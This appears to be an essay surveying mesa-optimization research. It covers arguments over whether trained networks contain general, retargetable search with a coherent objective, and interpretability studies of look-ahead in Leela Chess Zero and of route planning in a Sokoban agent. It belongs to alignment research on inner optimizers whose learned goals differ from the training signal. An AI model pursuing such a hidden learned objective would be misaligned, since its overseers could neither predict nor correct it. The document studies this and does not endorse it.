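The best defence of a separate objective starts from what a capable system has to do. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) describes an acquaintance whose jobs over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for a website and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He did most of these things only once, so he can't have had a practised routine for each. johnswentworth defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad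 range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a process is *retargetable*, meaning that its goal is one of its inputs and so cannot be built into the rest of the process.

A system with a single final goal may need this ability too. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, someone can first look for a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different end point. A route finder with Seattle built in can plan only the last leg, so planning the whole trip this way requires one that accepts other end points. NicholasKees and janus make the same argument. They also speculate that gradient descent may favour separate parts for the same reason programmers do, which is that a change inside one part is less likely to break another if the two exchange only a few values.

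The argument from subproblems is convincing about subgoals but much less so about the final objective. The warehouse robot might have one part that finds a way to any place it receives, and another that gives it the lift, then the second floor, then dock 3 as targets. A researcher could find and replace the current target, but it would be "lift" at one moment and "dock 3" at another, and overwriting it with "dock 5" would redirect only one parcel. The robot keeps delivering to dock 3 because of the part that supplies the targets, which may be a fixed list that evaluates nothing. One use johnswentworth suggests for the idea is to make a system safe by giving its search a new target, but people would have to control the part that supplies the targets as well as the slot that holds them.

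### Candidates that are not solutions

In a written program, candidates are usually things such as routes, formulas or positions, which are easy to test or score.

People often plan differently. johnswentworth wrote the essay after finding that colleagues who doubted a safety proposal were picturing search as "babble and prune", in which a system produces candidate solutions and discards the unpromising ones. The essay's counterexample is a shopping trip. With some numbers added, suppose that a week has 30 possible time slots, the town has 12 shops, and there are five routes to each shop. That makes 30 × 12 × 5 = 1,800 complete plans. A busy shopper might proceed as follows:

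1. Check the 30 slots against the calendar, which leaves two.
2. Check whether each of the two allows going straight home with the frozen food, which leaves one.
3. Compare the 12 shops by their distance from wherever the shopper will be at that time.
4. Compare the five routes to the nearest shop.

This takes 49 checks instead of 1,800, and no complete plan exists until the end. The shopper starts with the calendar because free time is scarce, while there is nearly always a shop nearby. The shopper needs fewer checks because they can settle one part of the plan, the time, before knowing the others, as with Simon's clicking safe.

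NicholasKees and janus give two reasons why a learned search might work on something other than solutions. The first is that constraints are usually simpler than solutions and remain useful when the goal changes. Almost any long journey involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. The second is compression. Chess masters remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit, so they memorize positions better than novices, except when the pieces are placed at random. Their units leave out most of the arrangements that never occur in play, which gives them fewer possibilities to go through. A network might hold its candidates in similar units that we have no words for. Failing to find complete solutions inside it would therefore show only that it holds no candidates in a form the method can detect.

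This led to a dispute about what counts as search. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) used "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best. Wentworth objected in the comments that people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agreed with this description but drew the opposite conclusion, that human reasoning is "not very search-like" if people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities where A* may evaluate millions. His least search-like example was Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard procedure that solves sets of linear equations without evaluating any alternatives.

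One can keep the generate-and-test template by saying that the candidates still exist but belong to another space. Leon Lang, a reader of johnswentworth's essay, asked whether something must still go through the options when a person satisfies a constraint. A website that lists the shops open on Sunday has to look through its database. The reply was that generating and discarding works badly when a problem has many dimensions but is fine once someone has reduced it to small pieces, and that most of the work is in the reduction. In the shopping example, the 30 time slots are the candidates and the calendar is their test. The General Problem Solver did something similar when it generated a subgoal, rated it too hard and dropped it.

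If this reply is taken too far, though, every computation becomes a search in some space. Oliver Sourbut raised this problem in a comment on the same essay. A standard formula for fitting a line to data gives the best answer to a wide range of problems, so it seems to meet the definition of general-purpose search. Sourbut would reserve the term for processes that generate proposals and then evaluate them. Someone who recalls the formula, considers whether it suits the problem and decides to use it has searched a little, but applying the formula isn't itself search.

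One can draw this line by asking the four questions about candidates and scores separately for each space. The first step qualifies because the shopper has several time slots and a test that decides which to keep. It would not qualify if the calendar displayed the only free hour. But saving the template this way creates a problem for the 2019 definition. The tests in the example are "is this hour free?" and "how far is it?", and neither is about getting food. A researcher could correctly identify and describe several real searches inside a network and still not know the network's overall objective.

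### A loop inside a fixed number of layers

In a hand-written search program, the programmer usually writes one set of instructions for expanding and scoring a candidate, and a loop repeats them until the program finds an answer or runs out of time. Newell and Simon argued for treating search as serial on the grounds that a processor can do very little at each moment.

Most current language models instead use *transformers*, networks that send their input through a stack of layers. Each layer reads what the earlier layers produced and adds to it, and after the last layer the network outputs probabilities for the next token. One trip through the stack is a *forward pass*. As NicholasKees and janus point out, information can only move up the stack during a pass, so the number of layers limits how many steps can happen in sequence. The layers also don't share weights, so if a search needs its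 evaluation function in ten places, training has to produce that function ten times.

Suppose that proposing options takes two layers and scoring them takes three. A network with 50 layers then has room for at most ten rounds, and each round needs its own copy of both parts. A written program can instead run the same few lines ten times. The need for copies weakens a main argument for learned search, that a search procedure is a compact substitute for a long list of answers, because much of the compactness comes from reusing the loop.

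A layer can do many computations in parallel, so a network might score a thousand options at once. This removes the need for a loop when all the options are available at the start, but not when the second round of options depends on the scores from the first, as in hill climbing.

Vendrov's main objection to the compactness argument concerns this limit on computation. A human programmer often looks for the shortest program that solves a problem and doesn't mind if it runs slowly. Training adjusts a computation whose size is already fixed, such as 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation the network uses to go through options is unavailable for better rules that would let it choose immediately.

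Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expected that penalizing long descriptions in training would favour mesa-optimizers, and that penalizing running time would disfavour them, because working out useful rules beforehand would save running time. They also conjectured, speculatively, that a circuit of simple logic gates cannot be a mesa-optimizer if it solves a problem with the fewest possible gates or the shortest possible chain of gates.

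One reply is that many systems do have a loop. Recurrent networks do, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that their ability to store intermediate results would make learned search more likely. A language model gets something similar by writing, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore carry out up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, describes a range that starts with models prompted to think step by step and continues with models that write plans to a scratchpad or database and use them later. If a model drafts three plans in its reasoning, criticizes each and adopts the best, the objection about layers no longer applies. This search could be learned, because nobody wrote a program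 to keep and discard the plans, whereas people did write one for Tree of Thoughts. But it takes place across many passes, so someone studying a single pass could miss it.

The other reply is that a short search can fit into one pass if it is spread over the layers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* and its readers discuss this for the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit. Suppose there are plenty of 2-kilogram boxes worth £3 each and 3-kilogram boxes worth £5 each. A simple rule is to keep adding the box with the highest value per kilogram among those that still fit. A more careful method, *dynamic programming*, works out the best load for a limit of 1 kilogram, then 2, then 3, and so on. For each limit, it compares adding a small box to the best load for a limit 2 kilograms lower with adding a large box to the best load for a limit 3 kilograms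 lower.

| Weight limit | Simple rule | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | £0 | £0 |
| 2 kg | £3 | £3 |
| 3 kg | £5 | £5 |
| 4 kg | £5 | £6 |
| 5 kg | £8 | £8 |
| 6 kg | £10 | £10 |
| 7 kg | £10 | £11 |

Once both boxes fit, each row has two candidates, and the method keeps the better one. A network could compute one row per layer, searching without a loop. The essay predicts that networks trained on such problems will not rediscover this method and will instead rely on rules that include parts of it. A reader expected networks to rediscover it whenever they have more layers than the largest weight limit. The reply was that such a finding would change the essay's position quite a bit.

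The two methods agree at 5 and 6 kilograms and differ at 4 and 7, so tests at only 5 and 6 kilograms would not distinguish them. A search over the layers should also fail once the limit exceeds the number of layers, although a collection of rules could fail on large problems too.

Readers also pointed to studies in which transformers seemed to run something like gradient descent on examples in their input. In one, a 12-layer network did about as well as 5,000 steps of ordinary gradient descent. Twelve layers cannot perform 5,000 steps in sequence, so the network was not running ordinary gradient descent step by step.

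### One general procedure for many problems

The General Problem Solver got its name from the hope that one procedure would work on any task. That hope was sensible for hand-written programs because programmers' time is expensive. Once someone has written A*, it can find routes in any city given only a map and an estimate of the remaining distance.

Training doesn't save effort in that way, and a large network has room for many special rules. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares current networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster relies on rules of thumb learned over years of play, much of it spent working through variations. The move may be the same one a long search would have found, but the grandmaster doesn't search in that second. The essay predicts that networks will contain a "messy stack of heuristics" that includes parts of search procedures and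 differs from one setting to the next. For example, a language model would use different internal machinery to suggest moves in chess and Go, although one tree search could handle both. If so, there is no sharp line between networks that search and networks that don't, and the ability to search increases gradually from one generation of models to the next.

The essay mentions that AlphaGo Zero's network played better than the best humans even without its tree search, with a rating of 3,055. It rightly treats this as inconclusive, since the network might have reached that level by using good rules or by simulating moves internally.

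Hubinger and colleagues themselves thought many models of the time were more likely to end up with heuristics. Developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, so it made sense to do most of the optimization during training.

Psychology went through a similar disappointment with people. According to Ohlsson, Newell and Simon first assumed that a single search strategy lay behind all the particular ones, and this failed because strategies vary with the task, with the person and over time. One of his examples is a puzzle about a tower of six coloured blocks:

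- the black block is between the red and the green;
- the yellow is further up than the red;
- the green is the lowest but one;
- the blue is immediately below the yellow;
- the white is further down than the black.

People can solve the same short puzzle in different problem spaces. One puzzle gives clues about the order of colored blocks in a tower and asks which block is immediately below the blue one. Some people picture the whole tower (yellow, blue, red, black, green, white from the top) and see that the answer is red. Others use the clues one at a time to rule out answers, without ever picturing the tower. Programs that imitated experts also gave reason to doubt the classical assumptions, because their makers could succeed by identifying what the expert knew, without much attention to general principles of problem solving.

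Ohlsson calls the theory of heuristic search "seriously incomplete", but he rejects only the idea of one strategy for everything. He still considers heuristic search the centrepiece of what we know about how people solve unfamiliar problems. Newell and Simon reacted by moving the general part of the theory into the machinery that carries out people's strategies. A network could likewise have general machinery, such as ways of storing and comparing options, without having one general search.

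The reply in favor of a general procedure is that it has an advantage when tasks vary. Hubinger and colleagues use a single maze to illustrate how it can save storage. A network can store every turn or store a method for solving mazes. If each turn takes one bit and the method takes 5,000, the list of turns is shorter for one maze with 1,000 turns. For a hundred such mazes, the lists take 100,000 bits and the method still takes 5,000. The method also solves new mazes, for which the network has no list. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on johnswentworth's essay, thought this last advantage was more important. A system that keeps meeting new situations can't have memorized the right responses to them, however much storage it has.

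Learning to predict people might also lead a model to search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a model which has to predict human decisions may need machinery for reasoning about goals and options, and could then use it for its own choices. They thought this might matter even when the task isn't explicitly about people, if the training data was produced by people, as it is for language models.

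However, a general procedure needs guidance, which usually comes from specific knowledge. Straight-line distance, for example, doesn't help with moderating an online debate. johnswentworth gives two ways around this. First, there are general methods for producing heuristics, such as dropping some of a problem's restrictions, which is where straight-line distance comes from. In the same way, ignoring everything about a shopping trip except time produces the heuristic "find a free hour first". Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a person with a full diary, finding a free hour first is a good way to plan a workout, a meeting or a cinema visit. A network could therefore learn one set of heuristics and use it for many goals, which would again favour a replaceable target.

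Whether training prefers compact procedures is less certain. johnswentworth argues that it does because a procedure that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it. For example, in a network with 20 weights that can each be 0 or 1, 2^15, or 32,768, settings produce a procedure that fixes five weights, but only 1,024 produce one that fixes ten. A process that picked among these settings at random would find the first procedure 32 times as often.

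In a comment on the essay, Vendrov said this argument doesn't hold for current methods. He thought that training favours weights whose squares have a small sum, which isn't the same as favouring a short description. He also argued that if most weights were free to vary, people should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having even half the weights free would be a lot of freedom, and that the two kinds of simplicity might turn out to be closely related.

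But Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong argument, and wrote that it had moved him substantially towards expecting procedures like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation they need. His own essay had already allowed that training might produce search where the environment has few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. With no shortcuts to learn, search takes little extra computation, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it. So the disagreement is now largely about which tasks and which kinds of network produce a general search. A network may well contain a limited search that relies on many special rules.

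### Search and coherent goals

The four assumptions matter for safety because of a fifth assumption, that a system that searches will have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues themselves said it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

Search may not be necessary for goal-directed behaviour. The warehouse robot could have learned a good turn for every kind of junction without ever comparing two routes. If it reaches dock 3 from any starting point and finds its way around obstacles, people can predict its behaviour by assuming that dock 3 is its goal. In a new building with similar signs, it might head for the wrong dock just as competently as a robot that searches. Vendrov wrote that training might select for goal-directed behaviour and internal representations of outcomes in a system that works like a thermostat. Such a system would contain something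 like a goal but no candidates to compare.

Search is not obviously sufficient either. A network that sharpens a blurred image by running a few steps of an optimization algorithm could meet the 2019 definition without having any aims outside the image. A robot that plans routes has to predict where they lead. If its predictions are good only in buildings like the ones it trained in, then elsewhere it will choose routes that it scores highly but that end at a wall. The robot would have a definite mesa-objective, but knowing that objective would be little help in predicting where the robot goes.

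This last case also shows why the internal definition is useful. Someone who knows that the robot plans with a map can expect it to fail where the map is wrong, but only watching it reach dock 3 gives no basis for that prediction.

The slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (2026) restate the definition of a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer, here gradient descent. This version doesn't mention a search space or an explicitly represented objective, so the objections to those requirements don't apply. But it also covers the robot that only follows learned turns, unless "optimizes" implies something about the robot's internal computation.

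## Chess and Sokoban networks examined for search

Since 2024, researchers have looked for signs of planning inside networks trained on chess and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Looking ahead helps in both games, and researchers can work out the right moves without the network, so they know what a search would have to find.

The experiments bear on three different claims: that a network represents future moves, that it has at least two options and something that decides between them, and that it selects by an objective researchers can locate inside it, as the 2019 definition requires. The first claim can be true without the second, just as a driver on a habitual route may have the next two turns in mind without comparing that route with any other.

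### A future move inside a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network takes one position, passes it through 15 layers, and outputs a probability for every legal move. A bot that used only this kind of network reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings.

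The network is a transformer with a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about a future move would be stored in the activations for the squares involved in that move.

The experiments in "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" needed positions that simple rules of thumb could not solve. From a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, those in which a much smaller network gave any of the winning player's moves a probability above 10% were removed. Puzzles that Leela failed were also removed, because a network that misses the solution may not represent it. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

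*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses what it stores on a particular square:

1. Run the network on the original position and note the probability of the right move.
2. Change one detail, such as adding a pawn, so that this move is no longer good, and run the network again.
3. Run the original position once more, but at one layer replace the activations on one square with those from the changed position.
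4. If the right move becomes much less probable, the network needed the information on that square.

Jenner and colleagues chose changes that affected Leela strongly but the small network only slightly, so that they would not just measure the response to an obvious new threat.

They measured the effects in *log odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the destinations of the first and third moves averaged 0.55, which turns 50% into 37%. In the example, the probability the network gives the knight move therefore depends on information stored at h4, which White's rook does not reach until two moves later.

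Part of this information passes through a single *attention head*, a component that copies information between squares. The head has 4,096 links between pairs of squares. Cutting the link from the third move's destination to the first move's destination lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting all the other links at once had a much smaller effect.

The other technique, *probing*, trains a small model to read a feature from the network's activations. Given the square where the first move ends, a probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the move by itself. Probing shows that the information is present but, unlike patching, does not show that the network uses it.

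Together, the results are strong evidence that Leela represents future moves in difficult positions and that these representations affect which move it chooses. But Jenner and colleagues looked only for the winning line, and said they had not tested whether Leela compares several lines, "what one might call *search*".

### Signs of a second line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for alternative lines in 609 puzzles where Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square where the third move of either line ends often made the first move of the other more probable.

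The network therefore stores information about the later moves of both lines, and this information affects the probabilities of their first moves. This is evidence that the network processes alternatives, but the comparison may be very simple. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of B's first move raises the probabilities of the others. The network could assess each line separately and leave the comparison to the final step, which people designed. Cruz did not isolate a number that represents the value of a whole line.

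Cruz also probed single lines further ahead and found some information about the seventh move, although the probes' accuracy was low. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had studied also carried information back from later moves, especially when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz concluded that the experiments could not show whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### A solution found and then dropped

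A network may represent a winning line and still play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output step to the activations at earlier layers, a technique called the *logit lens*, to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output.

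They collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and repeated the patching and probing. Leela's look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles Leela solved. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one position, cutting the link described above lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was therefore using a continuation of a move it did not play, so it represents more than a forecast of its own next moves.

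In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers bias Leela towards safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before.

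This is good evidence that a preference for safety overrides many of the solutions, though Sandmann and colleagues did not find out how the network implements it. The preference isn't simply a fault, since most chess positions do not call for a sacrifice and the last layer raised the network's rating in their tournament from 1,670 to 2,268.

The forgotten puzzles also make Leela's objective harder to locate, because the moves Leela chose in them usually did not maximise the network's second output, an estimate of the game's result. Sandmann and colleagues compared this estimate after the right move and after the move Leela chose. It was higher after the right move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles.

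Leela, like AlphaZero, is trained to match each move's share of the visits in a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average. So Leela's choices in these positions maximize neither its own estimate of the result nor the quantity that training rewarded.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets.

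Most researchers have examined a network whose design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its activations over to the next move, so it has the loop that a single pass through a transformer lacks. During training, it earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every step. Nobody gave it a search procedure or a model of what its moves would do.

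Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction (if any) in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction (if any) from which the agent will next step onto it. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed arrows that usually joined boxes to targets. The arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several routes at once. In some levels, a longer route replaced a short one that proved impossible.

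To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. Adding these patterns at the last layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of trials and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

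The plans therefore affect what the agent does. The evidence that it evaluates them was weaker at this stage. It was mainly examples in which the arrows changed, and a route can disappear either because the network compared it with a better one or because new information about a wall reached that part of the board.

### What extra thinking time gains

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which let the network run more times before the first move. The arrows then predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. In versions saved during training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once probes could decode its plans well.

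In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured how extra waiting steps affected the agent's success rate. Six extra steps raised the rate by 4.7%, and waiting for more than 16 lowered it slightly. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait. Waiting gave the network time to find a plan that did not block the other boxes.

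The agent also gave itself time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the circles near the start of a level. When the researchers trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those agents often stood still instead of circling. While the agent circled, its plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at similar times in other episodes.

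Extra time would help many procedures that improve a plan gradually, including ones that never compare two plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more narrowly, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network does not do this. They had not found two plans present at the same time, or a value attached to each plan. The number of extra steps a level needed was also unrelated to the number of nodes A* expands on it.

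### How the network builds and drops a route

A year later, a largely overlapping team reached a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which read the network's activations directly instead of through probes. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called *channels*, with one number for each square of the board. Many channels stand for a direction, and a high number on a square means that a box there will move in that direction.

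Suppose that a box in the top left corner of a three-by-three area has to reach the bottom right. In a simplified version with one channel for each direction, the route "down, down, right, right" looks like this:

```
Down channel     Right channel
1 0 0            0 0 0
1 0 0            0 0 0
0 0 0            1 1 0
```

The network builds such a route in stages:

1. *Starting.* It places high numbers next to the boxes and the targets.
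2. *Extending.* Small grids of weights, called *kernels*, copy a high number to the next square along. Some work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. Extending straight ahead is stronger than turning.
3. *Stopping and pruning.* Walls produce negative numbers. The same kernels pass these back along the route, which weakens it and allows another to grow.
4. *Choosing.* Where two routes need the same square for different directions, each direction's channel lowers the other's number, and the higher one wins.

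The route "right, right, down, down" would also solve the example. Both routes start at the box, where one needs a high number in the down channel and the other needs a high number in the right channel. If the down number is 0.6 and the right number is 0.5, the gap widens until only "down" remains. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a level with two equally good routes. Both were visible at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active.

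The researchers tested pruning in a Sokoban level where a route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall. Normally, the negative numbers from the wall spread back to the last fork, and the network found the correct branch. When they made those numbers positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

They also erased what the direction channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. This reduced the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the remaining channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are 59 direction channels and 37 others, but erasing only 37 direction channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

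These experiments give much better evidence that the network compares routes than the redrawn arrows did. The network holds two possible routes, a number on each affects which one it keeps, and the comparison stops when researchers remove a known set of weights. But the network compares pieces of routes square by square and does not add up a score for each complete plan, so a researcher who looked only for complete plans with one value each would miss the comparison.

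### Is the objective there too?

Taufeeque and colleagues go further in the 2025 paper, presenting the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent. They exclude the gradient-like updates that others have reported inside transformers, because fitting a line to examples is not agentic behaviour. In their view, the numbers in the direction channels resemble a learned value function. Targets raise these numbers, obstacles lower them, and the network moves in the direction with the highest number.

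Taufeeque and colleagues found that these numbers don't reflect a route's length at all, even though training deducted 0.1 points for each step and a longer route should therefore have a lower value. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the kernels extend every route by a few squares at a time, and the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

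The agent's preference for short routes therefore comes from the generator's timing, not from the score. Its aim of reaching targets also comes partly from the generator, which grows routes backwards from the targets. As with the warehouse robot that proposed only routes to dock 3, the agent's goal cannot be identified from its scores alone.

Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one applies the 2019 definition. The 2025 paper describes a mesa-optimizer as "an AI that learns to pursue goals via internal reasoning", and the network fits that description well. It is harder to argue that the network contains an explicitly represented objective, as the 2019 definition requires. The numbers in its channels encode which way to push a box from a given square, so they are closer to an evaluation function that guides the search than to an objective.

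### The four questions

| | Leela's network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the candidates? | the designed output step lists the moves; the source of the lines behind them is unknown | kernels that extend routes from boxes and targets |
| Can someone change the scoring alone? | not shown; researchers could weaken the preference for safety | only partly, because the same kernels extend routes and spread the scores |
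| Does the score affect what the network keeps or returns? | yes for single moves; nobody has isolated a score for a line | yes, the stronger piece of a route suppresses the weaker |
| Does the network return the item it scored? | it returns one move and only represents the rest of the line | it returns one step of a route that it keeps and revises |

The Sokoban network fits the generate-and-evaluate template, although its generator and scores share weights. Leela's choice between legal moves also fits, but this is not very informative, because any network that assigns a probability to each move would fit too. It is still an open question whether Leela also generates and scores lines of play before choosing a move.

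### What these methods can miss or impose

NicholasKees and janus warned in 2022 that a negative result may only mean that the network holds its candidates in a format the method cannot detect, and that a positive result may have a quite different cause. Interventions don't remove the problem, because features depend on one another. It isn't clear, for example, what it would mean to make a chess network treat a king as safe while changing nothing else.

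The 2024 Sokoban study found no competing plans, but reading the network's channels directly revealed them. The early probes missed them probably in part because researchers had trained the probes to give each square only the direction that a box or the agent actually took later, so a rejected route counted as an error. The 2025 paper also reports that the probes gave weight to channels that correlated with the plan but were not part of it. Changing the agent-movement channels altered the agent's next action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The 2024 team had noted that the network might be searching in a way they had not tested for.

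The opposite danger is that researchers find the textbook's parts because they went looking for them. Bush and colleagues chose in advance which features to probe for, and terms such as "backtracking" and "value function" come from hand-written programs. To guard against this, they compared their probes with others that saw only the board, and their interventions with random ones. The 2025 study provides stronger evidence, because Taufeeque and colleagues used their description of the network to predict the results of new changes. They reasoned that stronger kernels would keep longer routes stable. When they multiplied the kernels' weights by 1.4, the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks of the same design. These results support their account of how the network works, though a sceptic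 could accept that account and still prefer to call the process spreading activation rather than search.

Nobody has a comparable account of Leela. Jenner and colleagues rely on agreement between patching, probing and cutting links, and acknowledge that they cannot describe the algorithm precisely. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions. Cruz adds that patching one square at a time can miss effects spread over many components.

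Both networks are also unusually convenient to study because they have separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers could guess where a future move would be represented. A language model planning a journey has no such grid, and researchers would first have to find where it represents the options.
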